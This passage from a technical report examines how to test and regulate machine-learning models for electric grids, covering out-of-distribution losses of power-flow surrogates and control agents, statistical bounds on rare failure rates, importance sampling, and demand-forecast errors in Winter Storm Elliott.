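Registering a test in advance would make later changes to it visible. Before testing, the developer would file the intended use, the measure, the threshold, its justification and the rule for drawing test cases with a regulator or laboratory. It would then have to file the result, even if the model failed. Medical researchers register clinical trials for much the same reason. Registration works best if a laboratory draws fresh test cases afterwards. Frequent retraining complicates the procedure because each new version may need another test, although the developer could keep the registered threshold.

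Registration does not fix a threshold that was too lax from the start, so supporters also propose outside review. The National Academies committee suggests one form of this, a separate test team, though a team inside the same company may face the same pressure to release the product. The committee also suggests having several teams write requirements independently, because close agreement is a sign that the requirements are sound. For a grid model, a neighbouring operator could write its own list of dangerous scenarios and compare it with the utility's.

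Suppliers may resist review to protect trade secrets. EEPower argues that regulators need to know what a system does, its authority, its performance record and its audit trail, but not how it is built. This information is enough to judge most thresholds, but a reviewer checking whether test cases resemble the training data would also need at least a description of those data. Review also takes scarce expertise, and a small electric cooperative may have nobody who can challenge a vendor's documentation.

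Minimum requirements for each tier would give such a cooperative something to rely on. A regulator could require only documentation for a maintenance forecast, a maximum missed-alarm rate for a model that advises on security, and limits on both missed and false trips for a relay. Each user could then justify stricter requirements for its own grid. Industrial safety standards already use safety integrity levels to link required failure rates to risk.

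This reply is a partial concession of the original position, because a minimum for a tier is a common pass mark for the uses in that tier. The remaining dispute is over how many tiers to have and who sets the values. The minimum would also have to specify the test scenarios. A 1% limit on missed alarms is likely to be much easier to meet on ordinary operating points than with two lines out of service, so a regulator that fixed only the number would let developers choose an easy test.

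## How far performance falls outside the training data

A regulator might limit missed alarms to 1% at ordinary operating points. If it knew how much worse a model would do at harder points, it could allow for the difference by setting a stricter limit on familiar data. If the drop in performance is large or erratic, the case for a certificate or a fallback is stronger, and a utility that documents its own evidence has to test each kind of change separately.

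There are two ways to measure the loss. Let f be a model trained on the distribution P, and let g be a similar model trained on the new conditions Q. Then

drop = R_Q(f) − R_P(f), and shortfall = R_Q(f) − R_Q(g).

An operator would notice the drop when conditions change. It reflects both how unfamiliar the new conditions are and how difficult they are, because some conditions are hard even for a model that has trained on them. The shortfall compares two models on the same cases, one trained on the new conditions and one not, so it measures the performance lost by not training on them. If the new conditions are easier than the old ones, a model can show no drop and still have a large shortfall.

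### Outages on a familiar grid

The topology of a large grid changes many times a day. *Power Grid Behavioral Patterns and Risks of Generalization in Applied Machine Learning* (Li, Drgona and colleagues, 2023) examined 24 hours of data from a utility in the eastern United States with about 20,000 buses and 17,000 lines. Comparing half-hourly snapshots showed 137 line status changes and 46 cases where a switch split one bus into two or merged two into one, or nearly four changes every half hour. Generators also started or stopped more than 300 times over the day. Many of these changes are routine, such as those for maintenance, and most of them probably have only local effects. But a model trained on a single topology will soon be working on one it has not seen.

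The same study tested anomaly detectors, which flag suspicious measurements. Several needed training data, so the group fitted them on ten topologies and tested them on three others. The more a new topology differed from the training data, the less reliable their scores became. Simpler detectors that forecast the next measurement raised false alarms whenever the topology changed. An earlier detector by Li and others, which takes topology into account, avoided the problem. The results are plots of anomaly scores, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size.

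*PFΔ* measures how well power flow surrogates perform outside their training data. It contains 859,800 solved cases on six grids, from 14 to 2,000 buses. For each case, its developers drew a set of loads, shuffled the generators' costs to vary their output, and removed up to two lines or generators. They kept a case only if a solver found a solution. The benchmark's four groups of tasks cover outages on the training grid, smaller training sets, grids of other sizes, and cases close to voltage collapse.

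Its measure is the power balance loss. A surrogate's answer implies an active-power mismatch Δp_i and a reactive-power mismatch Δq_i at each bus, and the loss is their combined size averaged over all n buses:

L = (1/n) Σ_i |ΔS_i|, where |ΔS_i| = √(Δp_i² + Δq_i²).

A perfect solution has a loss of zero. The calculation requires only the surrogate's output and the known quantities, not the solver's answer. Values are in per-unit, and 1 normally stands for 100 MVA on these test grids, so a loss of 0.03 is a mismatch of about 3 MVA at the average bus.

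The table shows the results for CANOS-PF, a graph neural network, on the 118-bus grid. Each version trained on 54,000 cases. The first number in each cell is the average loss, and the number in brackets is the largest mismatch at a single bus.

| Outages in the training data | Tested with none | Tested with one | Tested with two | Tested close to collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 (2.1) | 0.70 (240) | 0.56 (230) | 1.1 (200) |
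| None or one | 0.038 (1.2) | 0.059 (9.1) | 0.077 (36) | 0.75 (49) |
| None, one or two | 0.040 (1.0) | 0.056 (6.9) | 0.063 (4.5) | 0.72 (40) |

The version trained only on the intact grid did 26 times worse on average after a single outage, and its largest mismatch grew more than a hundredfold. Very little of this came from the difficulty of the new cases, since the version trained on outages scored 0.056 on them. These tests are out-of-distribution for the version trained on the intact grid, because it saw no outages in training, although *PFΔ* classes them as in-distribution because the grid stays the same.

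Training on single outages removed most of the loss on double outages. The average with two elements out fell from 0.56 to 0.077, slightly above the 0.063 of the version trained on double outages. The other two surrogates in the benchmark also improved. This helps developers, because a grid has far fewer possible single outages than possible pairs.

The worst case recovered less well. With two elements out, the largest mismatch was 36 for the version trained on single outages and 4.5 for the version trained on pairs. The 36 varied widely between training runs, so the eightfold difference is approximate. Even so, the two versions would have rated nearly equal under a standard based only on averages.

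The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. When the developers cut the training set to 18,000 cases but kept all three kinds of case, the average loss with two elements out of service roughly doubled, from 0.063 to 0.13. Training on 54,000 cases without outages raised the loss ninefold.

### A grid the model has never seen

Surrogates did much worse on grids they had not been trained on. *PFΔ* tested surrogates trained on the 118-bus grid, with up to two outages, on grids of 57 and 500 buses. The table gives the average loss with every element in service, again with the largest mismatch in brackets. PowerFlowNet is trained on the solver's solutions, while GNS-S is trained to reduce the mismatch directly.

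| Surrogate | 57 buses | 118 buses (training grid) | 500 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANOS-PF | 1.7 (45) | 0.040 (1.0) | 23 (700) |
| PowerFlowNet | 2.3 (12) | 0.34 (10) | 83 (1,900) |
| GNS-S | 33 (300,000) | 0.35 (11) | 24 (590) |

A loss of 23 corresponds to a mismatch of 2,300 MVA at the average bus, which is more than most power plants produce. An operator could not use such an answer. Performance also fell on the smaller grid, although for CANOS-PF and PowerFlowNet it fell much less there than on the larger one.

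The conventional solver also had trouble with these cases. Starting with every voltage at its nominal value, it converged on 95.2% of the cases with 57 buses, 65.7% with 118 and 43.4% with 500. The mismatch was around a hundred-thousandth or less in the cases where it converged. An operator would at least know when the solver had failed, whereas a surrogate always returns an answer.

Sanghi and colleagues tried to reduce the loss on the 500-bus grid by training surrogates differently. They trained CANOS-PF, PowerFlowNet and a simpler graph network called GraphConv on the 30-, 57- and 118-bus grids, separately and together. They also trained each surrogate on the 500-bus grid, so their results give both the shortfall and the drop.

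Their first change was to train directly on the power balance loss. PowerFlowNet and GraphConv normally train on squared error, which rewards matching the solver's answers on the training grids. Voltages and angles that are typical of a small grid may not be typical of a large one, but the power balance equations hold on every grid, so a network trained to satisfy them is more likely to learn something that applies to new grids. PowerFlowNet and GraphConv improved substantially, but CANOS-PF did not, probably because its usual training already includes a penalty for power balance mismatches.

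Training on the power balance loss also makes it easy to add altered cases, because they don't have to be solved first. The group multiplied the electrical values of each line and transformer by a random factor, which for CANOS-PF typically changed them by about 10%. *PFΔ* varies loads, generators and topology but leaves these values fixed, so a surrogate trained on a few small grids may otherwise fit only the narrow range of values in them. With the altered values, CANOS-PF's average loss on the 500-bus grid fell by 54.6% when it was trained on the 118-bus grid, and by 41.6% when it was trained on all three small grids. PowerFlowNet also improved, mostly when trained on all three. GraphConv didn't improve significantly because it doesn't take line values as an input.

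These are large reductions, but they apply to a very large loss. If the loss started at the 23 in the table above, a cut of 54.6% would leave about 10, more than 200 times what CANOS-PF achieved on its own grid. Sanghi and colleagues started from a different baseline, so this only illustrates the scale. Altering line values doesn't change the number of buses or the layout of the small grids, so a surrogate trained on them still has no examples of how power spreads across a grid several times larger. Training on all three grids together did no better than training on the largest alone, so variety among small grids doesn't seem to make up for the missing examples. The remaining gap may be wider than measured, because the group didn't tune the reference surrogates for the 500-bus grid.

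Adding random outages to the training data did not reliably improve performance on a different grid, and it sometimes made CANOS-PF and PowerFlowNet worse. In the double-outage result, by contrast, training on outages did prepare a surrogate for further outages on the same grid. The group did not check whether the altered grids had a feasible solution, so infeasible cases may also explain the poor result.

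The averages also understate the failure here. In one setting the average mismatch was 17, but the worst bus reached 775, about 45 times as much. In one exception, the best version of CANOS-PF trained on small grids had a worst mismatch almost as low as that of the version trained on the 500-bus grid. Neither of the other surrogates repeated this, and the result covers only one target grid. Sanghi and colleagues treat closing the gap as a condition for trustworthy deployment.

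### New operating conditions

On an unchanged grid, the conditions that matter most are those close to collapse. *PFΔ* generated such cases by raising loads and generation together in small steps until it reached the last point at which the power flow equations still have a solution. CANOS-PF did badly on these cases even after training on double outages (last column of the first table).

When cases at or near the limit made up half of the training set, the average loss close to collapse fell from 0.72 to 0.43. When they made up the whole set, it fell to 0.37, but the loss on ordinary cases rose from 0.040 to 0.45. So roughly half of the loss close to collapse was due to unfamiliarity with such cases, and much of the rest seems to come from their difficulty. A utility might do better with two surrogates, or with a solver for the hard cases, than with one surrogate for all cases.

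The benchmark does not test whether a surrogate recognises a case that has no solution, because the developers discarded those cases. This omission is important for operators because the voltage may collapse in a state beyond the limit.

A gradual change in the generation mix reduced performance much less. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-data fusion framework for frequency security assessment in low-inertia power systems*, studied the 3,734-node grid of Yunnan province in China, where inverter-connected plants leave less spinning mass to steady the frequency. For a given operating point and fault, the models predicted how fast and how far the frequency would fall and where it would settle, then classified the case as secure, warning or insecure. Detailed simulations provided the correct answers.

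The group compared three kinds of model:

- a graph neural network that learned only from simulated cases;
- a simplified physical model that treats the whole grid as one equivalent system;
- a combined model, which first learned from the simplified physics over a wide range of conditions and then from the simulated cases, with built-in limits on how its outputs can relate to one another.

The data-driven and combined models trained on cases in which renewables supplied 45% or 55% of generation. The held-out test cases were at 40%, 50% and 60%. On these, the data-driven model's accuracy fell from 97% to about 94%. The physics-based model stayed at about 93% because its equations don't depend on training data, and the combined model stayed at about 98%.

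Zhang and colleagues describe the data-driven model's predictions of the frequency measures as degrading catastrophically. Its classification performance degraded less, with the error rate roughly doubling. It was still slightly more accurate at classification than the simplified physics model, whose accuracy was more stable.

The test was also fairly easy. A share of 50% lies between the two training shares, and 40% and 60% are each only five points beyond them. The combined model also had an advantage. Its first round of training covered a wider range than normal operation, so the held-out conditions were probably not entirely new to it. In one set of winter cases, the combined model made only one mistake, but it was a missed alarm, in which the model classed a fault that called for a warning as secure. The main comparison on held-out shares reports only averages, so it doesn't show how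 far off the worst predictions were.

Unrealistic training data can lower a model's performance even when nothing on the grid has changed. Li and colleagues found that nearly every half hour of the day was the peak for some of a utility's roughly 10,000 individual loads, but many developers generate training cases by scaling all loads up and down together. The group trained neural networks for optimal power flow on artificial loads for grids with 30 and 57 buses. They scaled the loads by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2, using one factor for the whole grid, one for each group of loads, or one for each load. On realistic test cases, the network trained with a single factor violated the grid's limits the most, and the network trained with a separate factor for each load violated them the least.

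The loads in this experiment's realistic cases moved in groups, so the best training set was more varied than the test set. This fits the advice from work on certificates to train on a wider region than the one where the model will be used. A held-out test can also mislead if a developer generates both the training and test cases by scaling all loads together, because the network will look good on states that rarely occur in a real grid.

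### Control agents

A control agent chooses actions, such as changing how equipment is connected inside a substation to relieve an overloaded line. Many researchers train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions in a simulator and is rewarded for keeping the grid running. The usual simulator is Grid2Op, from the French grid operator RTE.

Clear tests of these agents on unseen grid conditions are hard to find. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) sets up 39 control tasks on grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations and measures the share of a simulated month for which each agent keeps the grid running. On the smallest grid, the best agent reached 0.99 with the help of a rule that left the grid alone when no line was near its limit. The best results on the larger grids were 0.29 with 36 substations, or less than nine days, and 0.28 with 118. These scores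 come from the end of training on the same tasks, so they show that the agents struggle on larger grids even in familiar conditions, which leaves little room for their scores to fall in unseen ones.

Other studies don't test familiar and new conditions separately. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested agents on a 14-bus grid against an opponent, a program that disconnects lines. They completed no episodes and survived less than 5% of the time steps. This low score shows that the task is hard, but measuring the effect of unfamiliar conditions would require a comparison with agents trained on the same disconnections. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) trained agents with and without an opponent, but scored them on training and test episodes together. *AutoB2G* (2026), a benchmark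 for controlling buildings in ways that help the grid, supports tests on other networks and conditions, but its own experiments were not designed for that purpose.

The best evidence comes from agents that learned by imitation. In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) trained neural networks to copy the choices of slower programs that simulate many actions before picking one. The training data covered a 14-bus grid with all lines in service and with any one of six lines out. The unseen cases had one of two other lines out.

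The group compared a plain neural network with two graph networks. The simple graph linked pieces of equipment only if they were currently connected, while the richer graph also included connections an action could create. Accuracy in the table is the share of cases where the network chose the same action as the program it imitated. The other columns show how many simulated days each network completed without a collapse when lines failed at random.

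| Network | Accuracy, familiar topologies | Accuracy, unseen outages | Days completed, familiar outages | Days completed, unseen outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.6% | 34.7% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Simple graph | 73.0% | 61.1% | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| Richer graph | 78.5% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Richer graph, trained on the unseen outages | – | 80.7% | – | 92.7% |
| No action taken | – | – | 46.6% | 54.2% |

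The plain network's accuracy fell by more than half, but its score for days completed fell by less than three points. De Jong and colleagues suggest that several actions are often good enough, so a network can differ from the program it copies without causing a collapse. They also suggest that a few difficult days produce many of the unusual cases, which lowers accuracy a great deal but affects only those days. A pass mark on accuracy would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about this network from a pass mark on days completed.

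The days completed also show why the drop is a poor measure by itself. An agent that did nothing completed 54.2% of days with the unseen outages and 46.6% with the familiar ones, so the unseen outages were easier. Both graph networks did slightly better on the unseen outages, which by itself would suggest perfect generalisation, but the richer one still fell 4.7 points short of the same design trained on those outages.

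Checking the agents' choices recovered part of the lost performance. In one version, a simulator tested each action first, and one of the slower programs took over whenever a line exceeded its limit. With this fallback, the plain network completed 94.5% of days with unseen outages and the richer graph network 95.4%. The graph network's lead shrank from 4.3 points to 0.9, so the choice of network mattered much less. Both still fell short of the network trained on those outages, which completed 98.5% with the same fallback.

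### Whether familiar scores or distances predicted the loss

Scores on familiar data did not predict which model would perform best after the grid changed. On the intact 118-bus grid, CANOS-PF's average loss was about a twelfth of PowerFlowNet's and a twentieth of GNS-S's. All three had trained only on intact cases. After one outage, CANOS-PF's average loss was 0.70, compared with 0.68 for GNS-S and 0.52 for PowerFlowNet. CANOS-PF also had by far the largest mismatch at a single bus. One likely reason is that it calculates line flows from its own voltage predictions, which can amplify errors. Among the control agents, the plain network was more accurate than the simple graph network on familiar topologies but 26 points less accurate on unseen outages.

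The models' ranking did hold in some tests. In Yunnan, the combined model came first and the simplified physics last on both the familiar and the held-out shares. CANOS-PF also kept its lead on double outages once it had trained on single ones. Scores on familiar conditions may therefore be a fair guide when the change is small. However, these studies compare only a few models each, and a utility would have to know beforehand that the change was small.

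Distance from the training data predicted errors somewhat better, though nobody tested it rigorously. Li and colleagues saw errors grow as topologies became less like the training set. In Yunnan, a model trained on few cases made its largest errors where a two-dimensional map of the cases' features showed no training cases nearby. Reducing many features to two dimensions distorts distances, so the map is suggestive at most.

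Simple counts of missing lines or extra buses were less reliable predictors of performance loss. The CANOS-PF version trained on the intact grid did no worse on average with two outages than with one. GNS-S, which was trained on 118 buses, did worse on 57 than on 500, although 57 is closer to 118. A measure of how much a change redirects power might work better. To find out, researchers would have to calculate this measure first, predict the loss from it, and then check the prediction on several kinds of change. None of these studies appears to have done so.

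Predicting how far performance will fall matters less for power flow, because checking the power mismatch usually exposes a bad answer. The simulator that checked the control agents' actions served a similar purpose, but security assessment has no similar check that takes little computation.

A regulator therefore could not safely apply a fixed discount to a held-out score. For CANOS-PF alone, the average loss rose by a factor of 1.3 from single to double outages when the model had trained on single outages, by a factor of 26 from the intact grid to a first outage, and by a factor of nearly 600 from 118 buses to 500. In the relay tests, macro-F1 fell by less than two points on unseen fault resistances. A standard would have to specify the kind of change and require tests for it, with the worst case reported alongside the average.

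All of these losses come from simulation. The Yunnan study used a model of a real grid but simulated the faults. Li and colleagues counted topology changes in real records but tested their detectors on simulated measurements. The other results come from standard test grids with artificial loads. Losses on a real grid could be smaller if operators avoid the extreme states that simulators produce, or larger if faulty sensors and errors in the grid model add to them. Forecasting is the main exception, because utilities can compare each forecast with actual demand.

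## How many tests a low failure rate requires

Testing each kind of change separately divides the available cases into smaller groups. Whether a group is large enough depends on the failure rate the tester wants to rule out. A few hundred cases can show that a model fails less than 1% of the time, but no feasible number could show that it meets the failure rates aviation engineers require of flight controls. Grid models fall between these extremes, and some are far easier to test than others.

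### Passing a test without failures

Suppose a model fails on each case with probability p, and the cases are independent. It then passes n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is high, such a run is unlikely, so the tester can reject every value of p that would produce it less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining value is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

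The approximation works for large n because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Drug companies use the same 3/n rule to calculate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

| Independent tests without failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
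|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

A utility can learn little from its own history, as the first row shows. A model that has handled 20 severe storms without a failure might still fail in one storm out of eight. At two such storms a year, showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take 150 years. Only simulation can supply enough cases, and only if the simulated events are the right ones.

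A test that allows no failures also often rejects models whose failure rate is below the limit. A model that fails on 0.05% of cases, half the limit in the third row, has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row. At 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, the chance is still only 74%. A standard could allow one failure and raise the number of tests to about 4,740, but it would have to set this rule before testing begins. It would also have to limit retries. If a model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% gets 20 attempts at the 2,995 tests, with fresh cases each time, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once.

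### Many windows from one event

The bound assumes independent cases, but windows cut from the same fault are nearly copies of one another. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, which researchers use when they test whole classes of students. For clusters of m cases with a correlation of ρ within each cluster, the design effect is

DE = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

and dividing the number of cases by DE gives the effective sample size.

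Suppose a tester cuts each of 100 events into 100 windows, and the correlation between windows from the same event is 0.5. The design effect is 50.5, so the 10,000 windows are equivalent to about 198 independent tests. If the model passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1.5%, compared with 0.03% if all 10,000 windows were independent. Cutting the events into more windows hardly helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed 100/0.5 = 200, whereas doubling the number of events would double the effective sample size.

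The design effect describes the precision of an average, so it applies only approximately to the zero-failure bound. The correlation ρ is also hard to estimate when the model makes no mistakes, because every result is the same. A tester could estimate it from a continuous quantity, such as the size of a surrogate's error, or cautiously assume that ρ is 1 and count each event as a single test.

What counts as one event depends on the claim. The 9,022 episodes in PROTECT-90 might count as 9,022 tests of a relay for the one network they cover, but they form a single cluster if the claim is about relays on networks in general.

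### Rates too low to test

Software engineers worked out the limits of this kind of testing decades ago. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers an aircraft system that is allowed to fail in only one out of a billion ten-hour missions. One copy of the system would run for about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is too little evidence to estimate the failure rate precisely.

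Even if developers repair each fault and extrapolate the improvement, reaching the required failure rate can take far too long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs. In one of them, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six faults. The trend would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

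Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

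A repair can also introduce a new fault, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. This requirement is hard to meet for learned models, because retraining can change every weight in a neural network. A utility that retrained its model each month would need another 2,995 tests without a failure each month to keep claiming a failure rate below 0.1%.

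These arguments apply with different force to different grid tasks. Butler and Finelli convert a limit on failures over time into a limit per input:

p = −ln(1 − P) / (K·t) ≈ P / (K·t),

where P is the acceptable probability of failure over time t, and K is the number of inputs per unit of time. The more often a system acts, the lower its failure rate per input has to be.

Suppose a utility will accept an average of one wrong output in ten years. A security-assessment model that runs every 15 minutes produces about 351,000 outputs in ten years, so by the 3/n rule it must pass about 1.05 million tests without an error. If each test takes a minute to simulate, running them all would take two years on one computer or about a week on 100. A relay that reads a new window every 5 milliseconds makes about 63 billion decisions in ten years, so it would need about 190 billion windows without an error.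 The actual number would be higher because neighbouring windows overlap and so are not independent tests.

Protection engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring failures per fault. Nuclear regulators similarly set limits per demand for shutdown systems, which act only when something else has gone wrong. At Britain's Sizewell B plant, the target was one failure in 1,000 demands for the main software-based protection system and one in 10,000 for a simpler hardwired backup. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that showing the stricter target with 99% confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests. The formula above gives about 46,000, and testers can simulate that many faults.

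IEC 61508, the main standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding integrity level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another part of the standard recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Adding what the assessor already knows

The zero-failure bound does not account for what an assessor knew about a model before the test. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the assessor's confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a demanding goal ε. Many sets of prior beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test.

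When the test produces no failures, the worst case is easy to describe. If the model meets the goal, its failure rate is exactly ε. If it does not, its failure rate is only just above the required limit b, where a bad model has its best chance of passing. After n clean tests, the confidence that the model meets the limit is at least

c = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of an assessor who is 75% confident that the failure rate meets a goal of 10^−5 and wants to show that it is within a limit of 10^−4. By this formula, reaching 95% confidence takes about 20,500 tests without a failure, compared with 29,956 under the zero-failure bound. Starting at 90% confidence would reduce the number to 8,300, and starting at 50% would raise it to 32,700. The Bayesian and classical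 numbers are only roughly comparable, because the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this model, while the classical 95% is how often the test would catch a model that exceeds the limit.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to self-driving cars, whose machine-learning software will sometimes fail during testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) had found that prior confidence could reduce the distance needed for one claim about fatal accidents from 275 million miles to 69 million. But if the tests included 43 fatal accidents, the conservative method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the others. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify.

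The reply to the classic arguments therefore works only if the assessor has good grounds for the initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini had already pointed out that an assessor who wants to claim a median of a million hours to failure after a thousand hours of testing must essentially believe the claim before starting. Zhao and colleagues expect much of the confidence in a vehicle to come from simple safety systems that surround the learned software and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. In a grid, a certificate of worst-case performance or a rule that blocks dangerous actions could serve the same purpose.

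Doubts about whether the tests are independent weaken the reply further. Salako and Zhao represent these doubts with a second unknown, λ, the probability that the model fails a test if it failed the previous one. The tests are independent if λ equals the failure rate. If λ is 1, the model either passes every test or fails every one, so a model with a failure rate slightly above 10^−4 would pass any number of tests with a probability of almost 0.9999.

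If the assessor with 75% initial confidence also has a 5% suspicion that the results are positively correlated, then in the worst case confidence rises to about 90% after 36,000 tests without a failure and then declines, reaching 43% after 300,000. It declines because a very long run without failures begins to suggest that something is wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao mention test cases that are too easy and checks that overlook failures. For a grid model, a simulator that never produces the difficult conditions could have the same effect. More tests from that simulator would not help, so the assessor would have to examine the simulator itself.

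Operators may care more about whether the model will work over the coming year than about a bound on its failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will run without failure over a number of future uses.

### Sampling dangerous cases more often

Random tests waste most of their effort on easy cases. Importance sampling draws the dangerous ones more often and corrects for this afterwards. If p(x) is the probability of state x on the real grid and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

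μ̂ = (1/n) Σ_i F(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i),

where F is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it does not. A state that the tester draws 500 times too often counts for only 1/500 of a failure.

Suppose one state in 1,000 is dangerous, and the model fails on 2% of dangerous states and on no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.002%. A million random tests would include about 1,000 dangerous states and 20 failures. If the tester makes half of the cases dangerous, 2,000 tests would also produce about 20 failures. The tester then weights each failure by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the oversampling. The estimate is 20 × 0.002/2,000 = 0.002%, with about the same precision from 1/500 as many simulations.

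Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, achieved a far greater saving on a grid problem. They wanted the probability that random demand and wind output would push the difference in voltage angle between any two connected nodes past its limit. Their method has four steps:

1. Calculate the probability of breaking each limit separately, and add these probabilities to get a total, μ̄.
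2. Choose one limit at random, with the more likely violations chosen more often.
3. Draw a grid state that breaks this limit.
4. Count all the limits that the state breaks, S, and average μ̄/S over many draws.

Every draw is a failure, so every draw contributes to the estimate, and dividing by S prevents double counting. In one problem with 5,772 constraints and 326 random quantities, the failure probability was below 10^−22. With 10,000 samples, the standard error was about 0.24% of the estimate. Plain random sampling would need more than 10^27 samples for the same precision.

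That saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Owen and colleagues used the linear DC approximation and normally distributed inputs, so they could calculate the probability of breaking each limit in advance. Nobody has a comparable list of failures and their probabilities for a neural network. A tester could use the method to generate states that break physical limits and then check whether a security-assessment model flags them, but the model's false alarms and other errors might occur in other states.

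Adaptive methods can search for the failures. In the cross-entropy method, the tester draws a first batch of cases, finds the ones closest to failure, and shifts q towards them before drawing the next batch. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes such methods substantially reducing variance under suitable conditions. But if a model fails in two very different situations, the search may find only one of them.

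A missed failure region is the most serious problem, because it doesn't show in the results. In the worked example, suppose the model also fails whenever a new type of inverter feeds a fault, which happens in 0.01% of states. If q never produces such a state, the estimate stays at 0.002%, while the true rate is 0.012%. If q produces one in every million draws, 2,000 tests will probably still miss it. If one does appear, its weight is 100, and the estimate jumps to about 5%, roughly 400 times the true rate. Owen and colleagues compared their method with another that was far better on problems with few random quantities, but the other method very seriously underestimated the probability of failure on their problems with many.

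Wrong values of p(x) cause a different error. If dangerous states are really one in 200 instead of one in 1,000, every weight in the example should be five times as large, and so should the estimated failure rate. The probability of 10^−22 is likewise reliable only if demand and wind follow a normal distribution far beyond any recorded values.

### Failures per event and failures per year

The error in p(x) changes the overall failure rate in the example, but it leaves one result intact: the model still fails on 2% of dangerous states, as long as the mix of dangerous states in the test is realistic. This is the conditional failure rate, which describes how the model performs once an event has happened. A utility also wants to know how many failures to expect each year:

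failures per year = Σ_i (events of type i per year) × (failure rate for events of type i).

A standard that confused failures per event with failures per year could accept a dangerous model. If a model failed in every major ice storm, and such storms came once in 50 years, it would average only 0.02 failures a year. Conversely, a relay that trips needlessly on 1% of transformer switchings may sound reliable, but at 500 switchings a year it would disconnect healthy equipment five times a year. The number of installations also matters. If each of a utility's 10,000 relays averages one false trip in 1,000 years, the utility will see about ten a year.

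Testers can measure the conditional rate by simulation. They can simulate 2,995 ice storms without knowing how often ice storms occur, although they need a realistic range of storms. To calculate the yearly rate, they also need the frequency of each event, which they have to get from outage records, weather data or expert judgement because simulating more storms doesn't reveal it.

Records of rare events, like short tests, may contain too little data to establish a low rate. If a utility has no major ice storm in 20 years of records, the 95% upper limit on the frequency of such storms is about 0.15 a year, or one every seven years. Suppose simulation has shown, also with 95% confidence, that the model fails in fewer than 0.1% of these storms. Multiplying the two limits gives at most 0.00015 failures a year, with at least 90% confidence because each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.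 If the model has instead passed only 20 simulated storms, the upper limit is about 0.02 failures a year, or one every 48 years. More simulation can lower the limit on the model's failure rate, but the limit on storm frequency depends on the weather, and a changing climate may make even a long record unreliable.

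## Whether the dangerous events can be specified in advance

A pass mark needs test cases, a certificate needs a region and an operating range needs boundaries, so all three rely on people to specify beforehand which conditions matter. For example, a model's failure rate in ice storms will be known only if someone thinks to test it on them. The recent emergencies described below surprised grid engineers. Investigators did not blame AI for any of them, but anyone who writes a test list for a learned model will probably start from the same expectations as those engineers.

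### Demand in a storm and in a lockdown

Winter Storm Elliott reached the central United States on 21 December 2022 and covered most of the east on 23 and 24 December. At the worst point, 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly out of service. Operators in the southeast cut off more than 5,400 MW of demand, the largest controlled disconnection on record in the synchronised grid of eastern North America. According to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), the main problem was a shortage of working power plants. Poor demand forecasts, the part of the event most relevant to machine learning, added to the problem.

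The inquiry team checked 64 forecasts of peak demand that eight grid operators had made one to four days ahead. Only eight of the forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December, while many operators aim for about 3% or less. PJM, the largest of the operators, forecast a peak of 126,968 MW for 23 December, but the actual peak was 136,010 MW.

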